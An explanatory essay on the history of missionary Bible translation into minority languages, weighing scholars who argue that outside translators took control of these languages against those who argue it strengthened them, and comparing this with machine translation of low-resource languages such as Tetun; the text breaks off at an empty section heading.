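# What Bible translation history shows about outside translators reshaping minority languages

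## How outsiders came to write down and translate minority languages

Christian missionaries, Bible societies and the local speakers who worked for them have translated at least some of the Bible into more than 4,200 of the world's roughly 7,400 languages. Many of these languages had no printed books before. The translators had to decide how to spell the language, which dialect to print and which words to use for God, sin or spirit, and speakers then lived with those decisions. Scholars still disagree about whether this work strengthened the languages or took control of them away from their speakers. The disagreement matters again because large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, now translate into some of the same languages.

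An *outside translator* is any person, organisation or machine whose translations into a language are directed, funded or approved by people outside the community that speaks it. A native speaker can be an outside translator if a society in London or Dallas pays for the translation and decides what goes to print.

### From the friars to SIL

Christians of the first centuries read the Bible in Latin and Syriac. *Missionization and Language*, by the linguistic anthropologist Dobrin, explains that two sixteenth-century developments changed the scale of Bible translation. The Protestant Reformation gave lay people in Europe Bibles in English, German and Spanish, and European conquest overseas brought missionaries into contact with languages that no European had studied. The first missionaries to work outside Europe were Catholics.

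In Spanish America, friars learned local languages to preach and hear confession, and they wrote down what they learned for later missionaries. The Franciscan Alonso de Molina published a dictionary of Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, in Mexico City in 1555. Domingo de Santo Tomás, a Dominican, published a grammar and a dictionary of Quechua, the language of the Inca empire, in 1560. Jesuits helped prepare a catechism in Spanish, Quechua and Aymara that was published in Lima in 1584, the first book printed in South America. The friars and Jesuits mostly wrote catechisms, sermons and guides to confession, and translated very little Scripture.

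Dobrin credits the early Catholic scholars with describing features that were new to Europeans, such as the use of pitch to distinguish words in East Asian languages. But they usually modelled their grammars on Latin, which distorted the languages they were trying to describe.

Protestants put the written Bible at the centre of mission because they believed God's word moves people most in their native language. A group in London founded the British and Foreign Bible Society in 1804 to fund and print translations. The busiest translators of the period worked at Serampore, a Danish colony near Calcutta, where the Baptist missionaries William Carey, Joshua Marshman and William Ward issued 34 translations between 1800 and 1837. The results were uneven. According to the historian Solleveld in *Language and the Missionary World Map*, Carey's Marathi version failed because his munshi, the local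 scholar who assisted him, spoke a nonstandard Marathi. Marshman learned Chinese by translating Confucius with the help of Joannes Lassar, a Chinese Armenian, and a Chinese assistant whose name nobody recorded. Marshman never went to China, and Chinese converts preferred other versions to his.

Outside translators normally depended on local speakers, as they did for the Amharic Bible. Abu Rumi, an Ethiopian priest living in Cairo, translated the entire Bible into Amharic, the language of the Ethiopian court. Jean-Louis Asselin de Cherville, a former priest and interpreter with whom he lived, then offered the manuscript of more than 9,500 pages to the Bible Society for £1,500. The Society, which usually paid £500, settled on £1,250. Its editors in England decided what Ethiopians would read, and took until 1844 to get the whole Bible into print.

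American evangelicals gave the work its modern form, starting in 1934 with a summer course that taught linguistics to future missionaries. The course, called the Summer Institute of Linguistics, became SIL International, which trains people to devise spelling systems, teach reading and translate. Its openly missionary partner, Wycliffe Bible Translators International, is now the Wycliffe Global Alliance and has more than 100 member organisations. For most of the twentieth century, a foreign team usually settled in one community, sometimes for decades. SIL has recently shifted towards partnerships with organisations run by nationals, such as the PNG Bible Translation Association in Papua New Guinea. In 1999 SIL and Wycliffe adopted Vision 2025, a shared goal of starting a translation within a generation in every language that still needed one.

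### What a project left behind

A translator working in an unwritten language first had to work out which differences of sound distinguish one word from another and assign letters to them, which gave the language an orthography (a script with spelling rules). Translators expanded word lists into dictionaries and notes on sentence structure into grammars. Missionaries also wrote school primers and ran reading classes so that people could read the printed Gospels. Dobrin notes that Bible translation projects almost always come with a literacy campaign. The Bible came out in instalments, usually a Gospel or a few short books first, then the New Testament, and sometimes, decades later, the whole Bible.

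Bible translations were often a language's first printed books, mainly because nobody else would pay for any. United Bible Societies' *Translation Statistics Listing 2025* (2026) includes the four Gospels in Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu with about 500 users, and it is hard to imagine a commercial publisher taking that on for profit. Governments of countries with dozens or hundreds of languages often lack the money and staff to produce schoolbooks in all of them, which Dobrin gives as one reason for SIL's success. Missions had donors and a religious reason to think that 500 readers were worth the expense.

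Chinese, Sanskrit, Sinhalese and Amharic already had old written literatures when the Bible societies reached them. Readers of these languages could judge a missionary version by established standards of good writing and reject it as clumsy, whereas in a language without books the missionary version could itself become the standard.

### How many languages have a Bible

The whole Bible existed in about 50 languages in the early 1800s. The number reached 100 in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, 200 by 1950 and 400 by 1998, according to Christian Today's *Wycliffe celebrate the 800th language with a full Bible*. Wycliffe Bible Translators (2026) announced the 800th in June 2026, so the latest 400 took 28 years.

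Wycliffe Bible Translators (2026) published the most recent count on 5 November 2026. The table shows it alongside two counts from the United Bible Societies (UBS), the worldwide association of national Bible societies, one from *Translations completed by Bible Societies in 2023* (2024) and one from *Translation Statistics Report 2025*. Each language appears in only one row, under the fullest translation it has.

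| | January 2024 (UBS) | January 2026 (UBS) | November 2026 (Wycliffe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bible | 743 | 795 | 810 |
| New Testament | 1,682 | 1,815 | 1,868 |
| Portions only | 1,261 | 1,511 | 1,553 |
| No Scripture | 3,710 | 3,272 | 3,158 |
| All languages | 7,396 | 7,393 | 7,389 |

Wycliffe and UBS currently both take their world figures from ProgressBible, a shared database that SIL manages. Leaders of SIL, the Wycliffe Global Alliance, UBS and the funding partnership ETEN conceived it in 2015, according to ProgressBible's *Our Vision*. The difference between 795 and 810 reflects ten months of additional work.

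The organisations count a year's Bibles differently. United Bible Societies (UBS) counts what Bible societies themselves published, which in 2025 included 13 first full Bibles. Wycliffe's annual report counts launches across the whole movement, and Mbah, in *Wycliffe celebrates ‘remarkable moment’ as Bible translation advances at rapid pace*, gives its figure as 28 full Bibles in the year to September 2026. Bible societies often work with other agencies, so two or three organisations can publicise the same Bible. This overlap also calls for caution about UBS's claim to have provided more than 70% of the world's full Bibles.

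UBS also reports that its 2025 translations were in languages with 566 million users. Most of those people already had a Bible. First translations accounted for 66 languages and about 32 million users, and the rest had new versions, revisions or study editions in languages as large as Vietnamese and Urdu. A language can lack a Bible or a place in national life and still be large. The languages with first translations ranged in size from Lelepa to East Oromo in Ethiopia, which has 10.8 million users.

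Counts from before the shared database are harder to compare. The World Christian Database's *glossary* (2024) gives 378 full Bibles among UBS-related societies in 1999, but Wycliffe now puts the 1998 total at 400. United Bible Societies' *Global Scripture Access Report 2016* left out 219 languages that had no reported first-language speakers. Totals can also fall, as when Wycliffe's count of full Bibles dropped by two between October and November. According to Wycliffe Global Alliance's *2025 Global Scripture Access* (2025), no such statistics are ever exact.

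Two other figures are easier to misread than the number of finished Bibles. Work was counted as "in progress" in 4,457 languages in August 2025, but 1,712 of them did not yet have a single translated verse. Wycliffe's list of languages still waiting for a translation to start had only 558 entries in November 2026, although 1,714 languages had neither Scripture nor a project. The list leaves out the rest because its compilers consider them too weak to sustain a translation or benefit from one, and outsiders have a large part in that judgement.

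### Three ways to render a missing concept

Every translation depends on a few dozen key terms, words that carry the source text's central concepts and that translators try to render consistently. Often the receiving language has no word that fits, and translators then have three options.

Translators can adopt a loanword, taking a word from another language and adapting its sound. Hawaiian has no *g* and ends every syllable in a vowel, so "angel" became *ʻānela*. Readers are unlikely to confuse such a word with an older idea of their own, but they won't understand it until somebody explains it.

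Translators can coin a word from existing parts. William Tyndale did this in 1530, when he translated the first books of the Old Testament into English. He needed a name for the goat that the Israelites drove into the wilderness bearing the people's sins, so he joined *scape*, a short form of "escape", to *goat*. Readers could partly guess the meaning from the parts. English speakers later used "scapegoat" well beyond Leviticus, and most people who use it today don't have a goat in mind.

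Translators can also use sense extension, giving an existing word a new meaning. Readers recognize the word immediately but may take it in its old sense. Missionaries in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, quarrelled over this. Wesleyan missionaries considered the Dutch clergyman Willem Konijn's early eighteenth-century Sinhalese version unintelligible and too close to Dutch idiom. William Tolfrey, a colonial administrator, therefore started a new translation with Abraham de Thomas, a Buddhist priest who had converted, and other clerics and former clerics. They put each verse into Pali, the sacred language of Theravada Buddhism, before revising the Sinhalese. Two learned priests who knew no English worked from the Pali to keep out English and Dutch expressions.

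Four missionaries whom Tolfrey had taught finished the translation in 1823. Samuel Lambrick, of the Church Missionary Society, and three colleagues objected that its concepts and honorifics were Buddhist in origin and brought heathenism into Scripture. They also thought it too difficult for the poor, and ordinary readers did need a glossary. The local Bible society invited Lambrick to do better but did not approve the six chapters of Matthew he produced. Solleveld calls the affair a translation war. Each side had a reasonable complaint, since avoiding foreign words had pushed the translators towards Buddhist ones.

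### How a translation model learns a language

Missionary linguists worked out a language's rules and wrote them down. The engineers behind modern translation systems mostly collect examples and let the system adjust to them, rather than writing rules for the language. Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical methods, which relied on counts of how often words and short phrases occur. Google moved it to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses its Gemini LLMs (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

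A neural translation model learns from parallel text, which is the same text in two languages, matched sentence by sentence. Software splits each sentence into words or parts of words and represents each piece as a list of numbers. During training, the model receives a sentence in one language and predicts its translation one piece at a time. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct piece more probable. Over many millions of repetitions, the predictions become usable translations.

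An LLM is first trained to predict the next piece of ordinary text, most of it in English and other large languages. This gives it some ability to translate, which developers then improve by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific set of data. The model handles a small language better because of what it has already learned about related and neighbouring languages.

When engineers do not have enough parallel text to train a translation system, they machine-translate sentences from the minority language into English and add the resulting pairs to the training data. They call this back-translation. Bible translators use the same term for a literal translation of a draft, which lets a consultant who does not know the language check it.

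Researchers call a language *low-resource* when it has little digital text or speech for training language technology. Such a language is not necessarily dying. Tetun, for example, has about a million native speakers and is an official language of Timor-Leste, used in its schools and media. Merx, Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Low-resource Machine Translation*, still class it as low-resource because open collections held fewer than a million sentences of it, it has relatively few speakers, and hardly any language technology researchers had worked on it.

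Their study concerns tetun.org, a volunteer-run translation service built in a way that is typical for small languages. The developers fine-tuned an existing multilingual model on Tetun and English text from the web, then trained a smaller, faster model to reproduce its output. The service cannot translate directly between Tetun and Portuguese or Indonesian, so it translates through English.

Models are also much better at reading small languages than at writing them. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) found that general LLMs could often make sense of a poorly supported language, but when asked to translate into it, they often produced text that was not even remotely similar to the correct version. A model that half recognises a sentence can still turn it into good English because it has seen so much English, but writing the small language requires the right word,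 ending and spelling every time. The effect of machines on a language depends on how well they write it.

### Are language models becoming the main translators?

LLMs may already be taking over from missions as the main outside translators of some small languages, but the evidence does not support this for most of them.

Yao says that Google Translate supports almost 250 languages, which reach 95% of the world's population but make up only about one in thirty of its languages. The widest system so far, built by Alastruey and colleagues at Meta, supports more than 1,600 languages, a little over a fifth of the total. It can translate from all of these with "non-trivial performance", which is a low bar, and into about 1,200 at the same level. Its makers say it understands just over 400 "sufficiently well", about double the number for earlier systems. For the full range of languages, they tested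 translation out of English on passages from the Bible, because few other texts exist in so many languages. How well the system would handle a clinic leaflet in most of them is unknown.

Missions still work in more than two and a half times as many languages as Meta's system supports, with translation under way in 4,351 by Wycliffe's November count. Some of those projects had produced nothing by then, and some teams now use AI tools to prepare drafts. Even so, for thousands of languages, the only organised outside translators at work are Bible agencies.

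Use is much harder to establish, and Tetun is the best-documented case. Merx and colleagues examined 100,000 requests made to a Tetun machine translation service between March and August 2024. Each month, the service had more than 70,000 users and translated over a million documents. Until June 2024, it was the only widely available machine translator for Tetun in Timor-Leste. Most use was on Android phones, 93% of which were registered in Timor-Leste, so the users were mainly Timorese rather than foreigners learning Tetun.

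About 70.6% of requests asked for a translation into Tetun, and English to Tetun made up 46.7%. Traffic peaked on evenings before school days and fell during the holidays, so the researchers concluded that most users were students. Science was a topic in 34% of the text by word count and health in 24%. Religion was the least common of the nine topics, at 7%. So a good many young Timorese were reading school material in machine-written Tetun, at a volume no human translation office could match. This is strong evidence that a machine can become a principal translator for a low-resource language, although this one was a small purpose-built model and not an LLM.

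It is less clear how widely the finding applies. Merx and colleagues expect it to hold for other low-resource languages with official status and a place in schools, but think it is less likely to hold for endangered ones. Students need a reason to want homework in the language, and in many communities school is taught entirely in another one.

There is little data on how people use machine translation for minority languages other than Tetun. Merx and colleagues believed their study was the first large-scale analysis of how people actually use machine translation. Google reports more than a billion people asking it for translation help each month and about a trillion words translated, but the pairs it names as most common are English with large languages such as Spanish, Indonesian and Hindi. Yao gives no figures for any small language. There seem to be no public counts of how often people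 ask general chatbots to translate into small languages, or of how many Tetun speakers moved to Google after June 2024. No one appears to have measured what share of new writing in any minority language, including worksheets and health notices, is now produced by machine.

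## The case that outside translation took control of languages from their speakers

Several anthropologists have argued that colonial translators took control of languages while writing them down. They argue that people kept speaking their own language, but outsiders had changed the meanings of many words and trained the people who now decided what counted as good usage. The most detailed evidence comes from Yucatec Maya, spoken on Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. The American anthropologist William Hanks spent sixteen years working with a Maya shaman whose rain ceremonies and cures seemed both Catholic and Maya. This led him to study colonial documents, and he published his findings in *Converting Words* (2010).

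### Reducción: reordering towns, conduct and language

Franciscan friars worked in Yucatán from the sixteenth century under a policy that the Spanish called *reducción*. Boidin (2017), in a review of *Converting Words*, explains that friars who talked of "reducing" Maya meant putting the language in order, not making it smaller, so that they could use it to persuade and convert its speakers. The friars built their convents with stones from Maya pyramids, and Boidin describes their work on the language in the same way, as purging it of idolatry and building with what was left.

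Before Hanks, historians recognised two aims in reducción. Urban (2011), in another review of the book, summarises them as gathering the Maya into towns and changing their habits and beliefs until they became Christian subjects of the Spanish crown. Hanks identified a third aim, to remake the Maya language. He calls the result *maya reducido*, a new variety that was neither simply European nor simply Maya.

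The three aims depended on one another. Each mission district had a head town with a convent, a church and a Maya council, and the smaller villages around it had chapels that the priest visited. There was about one priest for every 1,600 people, so Maya assistants did much of the daily work, teaching the children and checking who came to Mass. People had to learn the prayers before baptism, and they recited them in Maya every day. Urban stresses this repetition because a dictionary cannot change a language by itself. Speakers have to adopt the new usage as their own, and Maya speakers did so by repeating the same words until they became habit.

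The friars preached in Maya, but Maya had no words for most of what they wanted to preach. They described each Spanish concept in grammatically correct Maya and then treated the description as its equivalent, a practice Hanks (2014) calls *commensuration* in *The space of translation*. For baptism, a colonial dictionary gives *oc haa*, "enter water", and *caa put çihil*, "twice birth". In ordinary Maya, "enter water" described a leaky roof, so the friars put the Spanish word *sacramento* next to it, which settled the meaning. Much older Maya inscriptions use "enter water" to mean dying, though it is uncertain whether the friars knew that.

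The Maya expression for baptism, "twice birth," was also the expression for Christ's resurrection. A Maya speaker who learned it therefore learned at once that baptism was a kind of resurrection, while a Spaniard would have learned this only from a priest's explanation.

Hanks finds five preferences behind hundreds of such choices. The friars assumed that every Spanish expression had some adequate Maya rendering. They used as few Maya roots as possible for as many Christian concepts as possible, so that people could learn the system. The root *oc*, "enter", for example, appears in the expressions for baptism, conversion and belief. They made the parts of each new word easy to recognise, as in *chochkeban*, "untie sin", for absolution. They fixed each word's meaning by using it in prayers. Where they had a choice, they took the more beautiful version, because they thought it would move converts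 more.

The friars had Maya assistants, and Hanks accepts that meaning passed in both directions. But the doctrine was fixed, so the Maya language had to change to fit it. Mexican Spanish also changed through contact with indigenous languages, but no Maya priest had the power to rewrite it. Boidin points out that the Maya could not convert the missionaries or translate their own religion into Spanish, and that they wrote none of the dictionaries or grammars.

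### From the catechism to the town archive

The new form of Maya spread beyond the church because the missions also selected and trained the scribes who kept the town councils' records in Maya. Friars taught the alphabet, and the scribes wrote the Maya they had learned at the missions. That became the usual way to write Maya, and then the language of legitimate authority. Restall, a historian of colonial Mexico, describes a similar pattern among other peoples. Friars taught the indigenous elite to write, and the elite went on to produce many records, mostly legal, in their own languages. Nahuatl records are the most numerous, with Yucatec Maya a distant second.

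Hanks traces the friars' vocabulary across different kinds of documents. Maya speakers wrote land papers that relied on Spanish ideas of property, ownership and government, and petitions against excessive tribute and economic exploitation. A petition was called an *okotba than*, roughly "weeping for oneself in speech", the same expression people used for asking forgiveness in confession and begging for mercy in prayer. Boidin finds this part of the book particularly convincing. When Maya leaders complained to the king about taxes, they described themselves as beneath his hands and feet and dwelt on their suffering, much as they would have when addressing God.

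Wording from the friars' catechism entered even the Books of Chilam Balam, Maya works of history and prophecy that the church banned and the friars tried to burn. Scholars have often read these books as a record of what the Maya thought before the friars arrived. In one passage the prophet Chilam Balam tells the Itza, a Maya people, to worship "One God come from heaven". The passage contains no Spanish, and nothing in it suggests a translation. Yet Hanks traces its phrases for "One God", for "in the truth of your heart" and for "believe" (literally "cause it to enter your heart") to the catechism.

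The missionaries always checked their translations against the Spanish and Latin, but Maya Christians had no reason to, since they knew and prayed the Our Father in Maya. Hanks writes that over about two centuries the new variety of Maya "ceased to be translation and became its own original".

### The Tswana missions, Swahili and colonial schools

The anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff (1991) argue more broadly, in *Of Revelation and Revolution*, that British Protestant missionaries drew the Southern Tswana into a European order of signs, wants and routines between 1820 and 1920. They call this process "the colonization of consciousness" and argue that the European order shaped even the Tswana's resistance. When black South Africans protested, they did so in the missions' terms, such as civil rights and freedom of conscience.

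The Comaroffs begin with the story of a clock that the London Missionary Society sent in 1818 for the church at its first Tswana station. Carved wooden British soldiers struck the hours. The Tswana said that the soldiers were agents of a distant king who would put them in a "house of bondage", and a missionary had to take the figures down and cut a piece off one to prove that they were wood. The Comaroffs think the Tswana understood the situation well, because the clock did stand for a future in which other people would set their hours. However, the story comes from an 1842 book by the missionary Robert Moffat, and it shows that the Tswana clearly saw what the missionaries wanted from them.

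Much of the Comaroffs' evidence concerns everyday life. Mary (2022), in *Conversion and Conversation*, explains that they rely more on archival details of hygiene, housing and dress than on oral tradition. Translation changed everyday words too, as when Moffat's New Testament used *badimo*, the Setswana word for ancestors, to mean devils. The name "Tswana" is also partly a colonial product, since the Comaroffs say the Tswana became a single ethnic unit in the nineteenth century.

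In *Language and Colonial Power* (1986), Johannes Fabian applies the argument to the colonial administration rather than the mission. He studied Swahili in Katanga, a province of the Belgian Congo, from 1880 to 1938, drawing largely on word lists, language guides and policy papers that Europeans produced there. He argues that the colonists appropriated the language. They needed one common language for a region with many, so they took a local form of Swahili, fixed its written form and promoted it for administration and religious teaching. Dobrin treats this as a particularly well-studied example of how colonial powers remade local speech, and also reports a stronger claim by other linguists, that such standardisation creates a new language rather than just promoting an old one. The Swahili case does not depend on missing concepts, because the colonists gained control by deciding which language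 people would need for work and government.

Joseph Errington's *Colonial Linguistics* (2001) adds the role of schools. As Dobrin summarises it, mission centres and schools gave some colonial subjects access to the prestigious written language, and so helped to create a class of educated workers with the skills and the motive to support an unequal order. The article surveys other scholars' research, so the strength of its evidence depends on the cases it collects. But it explains why outsiders no longer have to enforce a new usage once a group of local people owes its position to it, a result that Hanks's friars could not have achieved alone.

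### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these studies support an argument that runs as follows:

1. The translator's text contains a concept for which the receiving language has no equivalent, such as baptism in Maya.
2. The outsider supplies one, by coining a word or stretching an old one, and decides what it will mean.
3. Print and schools teach the new word until it is familiar. In Yucatán, recitation and handwriting did much of this work, and the friars never published their Maya dictionaries.
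4. Speakers then need the new vocabulary even to describe their own practices. Maya landowners wrote about their own land in it, and Maya prophets wrote their own prophecies in it.
5. Authority over the language passes to the people trained in the new usage, who can now tell everybody else that they are speaking badly.

If all five steps hold, a community can lose control of its language even if nobody forbids its use. This makes the argument more interesting than the familiar complaint about schools that punished children for speaking their mother tongue. Goodwill is also not much of a defence, since the friars learned Maya well and wanted their translations to be clear and beautiful, and this helped the new words spread.

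Boidin reports that people in Yucatán today say that they are not Maya and that they speak only a mixed kind of Maya, not the legitimate one. Speakers of Guarani in Paraguay and northern Argentina say much the same about their own speech. These native speakers think that somebody else has the real version of their language, which gives some support to the argument that outsiders took control of it. The friars cannot be responsible for all of this, since Spanish has also influenced both languages in other ways for centuries.

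### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest step is the claim that speakers came to *need* the new vocabulary to talk about their own lives. The documents prove only that Maya writers used it. Mission-trained scribes wrote most of the documents, largely for legal purposes, and probably wrote as the missions had taught them. Everyday conversations, such as a farmer talking to his wife about the rain or to a shaman about an illness, mostly went unrecorded.

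The banned books are weaker evidence for this case than they seem. Boidin points out that their writers were often former Maya priests who had become choirmasters and teachers in the missions, so their use of mission language is not very surprising. The friars also read the books they confiscated and may have studied them. Some phrases that seem borrowed from the catechism could therefore have entered it from Maya books, and Boidin thinks mutual influence is more plausible than a one-way spread from the missions. She also suspects that by explaining behaviour through habit and social position, Hanks overstates the result and underrates how well the people involved understood what was happening to them.

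The last step also has a problem, because in Yucatán authority over the language passed largely to Maya people, some of whom had held authority before. The friars kept control of doctrine and preaching, but not of writing. Hanks (2015) argues in *Alphabetic Literacy and Colonial Process in Yucatán* that the alphabet was so flexible and portable that the missions could not control it once Maya people had it. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Maya rebels were using the friars' Maya against the order that had created it. Urban takes this to be Hanks's main point, and says that anyone who reads the book as a story of domination has missed it. By Hanks's own account, then, speakers also took control back in the best-documented case for lost control.

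J. D. Y. Peel, a British scholar of the Yoruba in Nigeria, offered a different starting point. Mary quotes his 1990 principle that the meeting between the pastor and the *babalawo*, the Yoruba diviner, comes first, ahead of both traditional religion and the mission. Peel still considered the missions important, and thought that modern Yoruba identity owed more to biblical religion than to the ancestral traditions that Nigerian scholars later revived. But if the meeting comes first, historians have to work out what happened from what each side did with the other's words, rather than from the missionary's intentions or the older religion.

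Jan Vansina, a historian of Africa, attacked the Comaroffs more directly, accusing them of over-interpretation, or reading far more into their material than it could support. Peel partly agreed. The criticism mainly concerned an essay in another of their books, but it is also a reason for caution about the clock. Other critics said that the Comaroffs relied too much on missionaries' narratives. The Comaroffs replied at length in their second volume in 1997, insisting that the exchange they described took place in daily life as well as in sermons.

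### Who applies the argument to AI

The studies of Yucatán, the Tswana and Katanga are about missions and colonial governments. Language technology researchers and translation scholars have connected this history to AI.

Ben Hutchinson, a researcher at Google in Australia, made an early statement of this case in *Modeling the Sacred* (2024). Hutchinson objects that engineers treat Bible translations as plain data, although missions often made them to win converts and some were tools of colonial rule. In August 2023 Hutchinson searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the field publishes much of its research. The search engine gave a different count each time, from 1,920 to 3,890 results for "bible" and from 291 to 547 for "quran". Because a paper can mention the Bible without using it, Hutchinson also checked a sample by hand. Of 88 relevant papers that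 mentioned the Bible, 23% were about machine translation and 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Papers that described the Bible mostly praised its size, convenience and number of languages, and rarely mentioned that it is a religious text.

Hutchinson recommends that researchers discuss in their papers the ethics of using religious texts, and consider questions such as consent as well as costs and benefits. They should also study how religious texts differ from other writing and what biases result, state their own religious and cultural position, and put the needs of marginalised communities first. Hutchinson does not weigh these concerns against the benefits of the technology, and concedes that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to maintain their languages.

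More recent writers focus on ownership. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, cite a 2025 handbook chapter by Stefan Baumgarten, who calls the present system data colonialism because the largest technology companies control and profit from other people's language. They also report that Māori communities in New Zealand claim their language data as a *taonga*, a treasure they own collectively, and want to control how anyone collects, stores and uses it.

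This complaint is about companies taking a community's texts, whereas Hanks's is about friars changing what words meant, and either can happen without the other. The Timorese students who read machine-translated schoolwork may have reached the third of the five steps, where schooling makes new usage familiar. Neither Hutchinson nor Moorkens and Jannet offer a case of speakers who came to depend on a machine's wording to describe their own lives. That dependence is also the hardest step to prove for the friars.

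## The case that translation strengthened languages and their speakers

Lamin Sanneh, a historian of religion at Yale, studied the same kind of missionary work as the Comaroffs and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Sanneh grew up in a Muslim family in the Gambia and converted to Christianity. While preparing a course on African Christianity, he noticed how readily Western missionaries had put African names for God into their Bibles. Muslim teachers, who keep the Qur'an in Arabic for worship, would not have done so. *Translating the Message* (1989) argues that using these names gave African languages new standing and helped their speakers resist the same missionaries.

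### Sanneh and the names for God

Missionaries needed a local word for God before they could preach. Carman (1989), in *Missions and the Translatable Gospel*, repeats Sanneh's stories about missionaries who arrived certain that Africans had never heard of God and then had to ask them his name, which the Africans found funny. By printing the local name, missionaries in effect conceded that Africans already knew God, and many Africans concluded that the God of their ancestors was the God of the Bible.

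In *Christian Missions and the Western Guilt Complex*, Sanneh (1987) asks what translation led to, and sets aside missionaries' motives because arguing about them ends in stalemate. In his view, a language fit for Scripture was as good as English, and its native speakers knew it better than any missionary. Converts could also read the text for themselves and hold the missionaries to it.

His examples include Matthew Ajuoga, a Luo who was helping missionaries translate the Bible in Kenya when he found that they had used *hera*, "love", for the Greek word for brotherly love. He protested that they showed Africans no such love, and in 1957 he founded the independent Church of Christ in Africa. Zulu converts whom missionaries had criticised for wearing skins pointed to Genesis 27:16, where Rebekah puts goatskins on Jacob to disguise him as his brother. Johann Christaller of the Basel Mission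 translated the Bible into Twi, a language of what is now Ghana, and compiled a dictionary, a grammar and a collection of 3,600 proverbs. Ghanaian scholars have praised the dictionary as an encyclopaedia of Akan civilisation.

These cases show converts using the Bible against missionaries, and a missionary preserving much more of a culture than he needed for preaching. Sanneh goes further, saying that converts with their own Scriptures "invariably" questioned foreign domination and that translation did colonial rule irreparable damage. "Invariably" is too strong. One early Gikuyu convert in Kenya had colonial power on his side against his own parents. He recalled that when his family tried to force him to undergo circumcision, the missionary threatened to take them to the chief, whom the British had appointed.

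Translation did not always shift authority within the church to native speakers. Samuel Ajayi Crowther, who led the translation of the Bible into his native Yoruba, became an Anglican bishop in 1864. In 1890 young English missionaries took over much of his Niger mission, and he resigned.

Sanneh later claimed that Christianity in Africa grew almost only where people had kept their own name for God. Wycliffe Global Alliance's *The Impact of Vernacular Translations* quotes this with approval. The pattern may be real, but a people that had kept its name for God had probably kept much else, including its language and its distance from Islam, and any of these might explain the growth.

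Sanneh is least convincing on Islam. He argues that untranslated Scripture left African languages without religious standing, and cites the Fulani reformers of northern Nigeria, since they adopted Hausa and lost their own Fulfulde. Yet millions of people elsewhere in West Africa still speak Fulfulde, and the reformers themselves wrote religious verse in both Hausa and Fulfulde, using Arabic script, so a religion can support a language without translating its holiest book into it.

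Carman, who admired Sanneh's book, objected that it mixes two claims. The historical claim is that translation was one important method of Christian mission, and Carman thinks Sanneh proves it. The theological claim is that translation is what makes mission truly Christian, which historical evidence cannot settle. Missions also spread Western culture directly. In India, William Carey's generation translated the Bible, but Alexander Duff later promoted education in English as the better route to conversion. In Carman's view, the translators stimulated regional languages, while the English schools gave educated Indians, including Christians, a divided culture.

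### Speakers as authors

Sanneh wrote mostly about what speakers did with a finished text. Other historians have found that speakers also helped make the texts. Peterson (1999), in *Translating the Word*, criticizes the Comaroffs for describing missionary writing as something Europeans made among themselves. A dictionary's compiler, for example, has to ask speakers what words mean.

Peterson compared two dictionaries of Gikuyu, the language of much of central Kenya. A. W. McGregor, an Anglican, published one in 1904, and Arthur Barlow, a Presbyterian who worked less than thirty miles away, published the other in 1914. McGregor translated *muthamaki*, a title for a powerful man, with words such as "emperor", "king", "magistrate" and "administrator". Barlow defined it as "one capable of leading others by advice and counsel".

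Peterson attributes the difference to the people each man associated with. McGregor owed his land and his first pupils to Karuri wa Gakure, a trader whom the British had made a chief. Land was less scarce around Barlow's station, and leaders there still had to earn their following. The dictionaries also differ on *tha*, the generosity that the poor expected from the rich. Barlow translates it as "pity, compassion". McGregor leaves it out, and for "pity" he gives words that mean making somebody angry or frightened.

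Peterson interprets that entry as reflecting the complaints of poor tenants. It could also be a beginner's mistake, since McGregor published within about three years of moving to Karuri's district, and the lack of a word is weak evidence that a custom didn't exist. The two versions of *muthamaki* are harder to dismiss, because each fits the local politics so well.

Speakers also did much of the translating. In 1934 the missionary Harry Leakey described how his Gikuyu colleague Mathayo had drafted the books from Leviticus to about the middle of Ezra, and how the two men had worked the drafts into final form. Barlow admitted in 1946 that renderings one Gikuyu helper or another had approved often failed when he asked what an ordinary person would take them to mean.

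In August 1928 Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, printed his own Gikuyu translation of a verse from Lamentations in *Mwigwithania*, the journal of the Kikuyu Central Association. The official Gikuyu Old Testament did not come out until 1950. The verse asks God to look upon his people's disgrace, and the next one laments that strangers have taken their inheritance. Settlers had taken thousands of acres of Gikuyu land, so readers would have seen the parallel. Kenyatta's translation is better evidence for Sanneh's political claim than most of Sanneh's own examples, although it shows that Kenyatta found Scripture useful, not that Scripture made him a nationalist.

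Some speakers gained more than others. Barlow's Gikuyu dictionary redefined *ngoro*, "heart", as the whole inner person, which suited a preacher who wanted individuals to repent. Peterson suggests that it also suited young converts who wanted to stop obeying their elders. He admits that the evidence is incomplete, but if he is right, the new meaning strengthened these converts at their elders' expense.

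In *Religious Encounter and the Making of the Yoruba*, Peel (2001) found a similar process on a larger scale. He drew on the journals of the Church Missionary Society's African agents, who were among the first literate Yoruba. He argues that these agents helped create the idea of the Yoruba as one people, and that conversion made Christianity more Yoruba. The journals are a much better source than European memoirs, but the agents were writing for the mission that employed them. Historians of Yucatán face the same problem with the Maya scribes.

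In Australia the speaker contributed more, but his community gained much less. From about 1825 Biraban, an Awabakal leader from the coast north of Sydney, worked with the missionary Lancelot Threlkeld on the first translations of Scripture into any Aboriginal language. They finished Luke and Mark and left Matthew incomplete. Carey (2024), in *The Colonial Bible in Australia*, calls Biraban the principal source for the translations, and in some cases the only one. The historian John Maynard, in *Linguists Biraban and Threlkeld*, describes Biraban as "the voice of knowledge" while Threlkeld did the writing.

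Biraban left no account of the work, so what he wanted from it is mostly guesswork. He died in 1846, and a printed edition of their Luke appeared only in 1891, after settlement and violence had destroyed most of the community that could have read it. The translations became useful much later. Carey considers Amanda Lissarrague's 2006 grammar, which an Aboriginal corporation supported, the most important breakthrough in reviving the language. The State Library of New South Wales also values a notebook by the American linguist Horatio Hale, who documented the two men's work. According to Eternity News' *On display*, the library calls Hale's work crucial to language revival in Newcastle today.

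### The Wôpanâak Bible and its return

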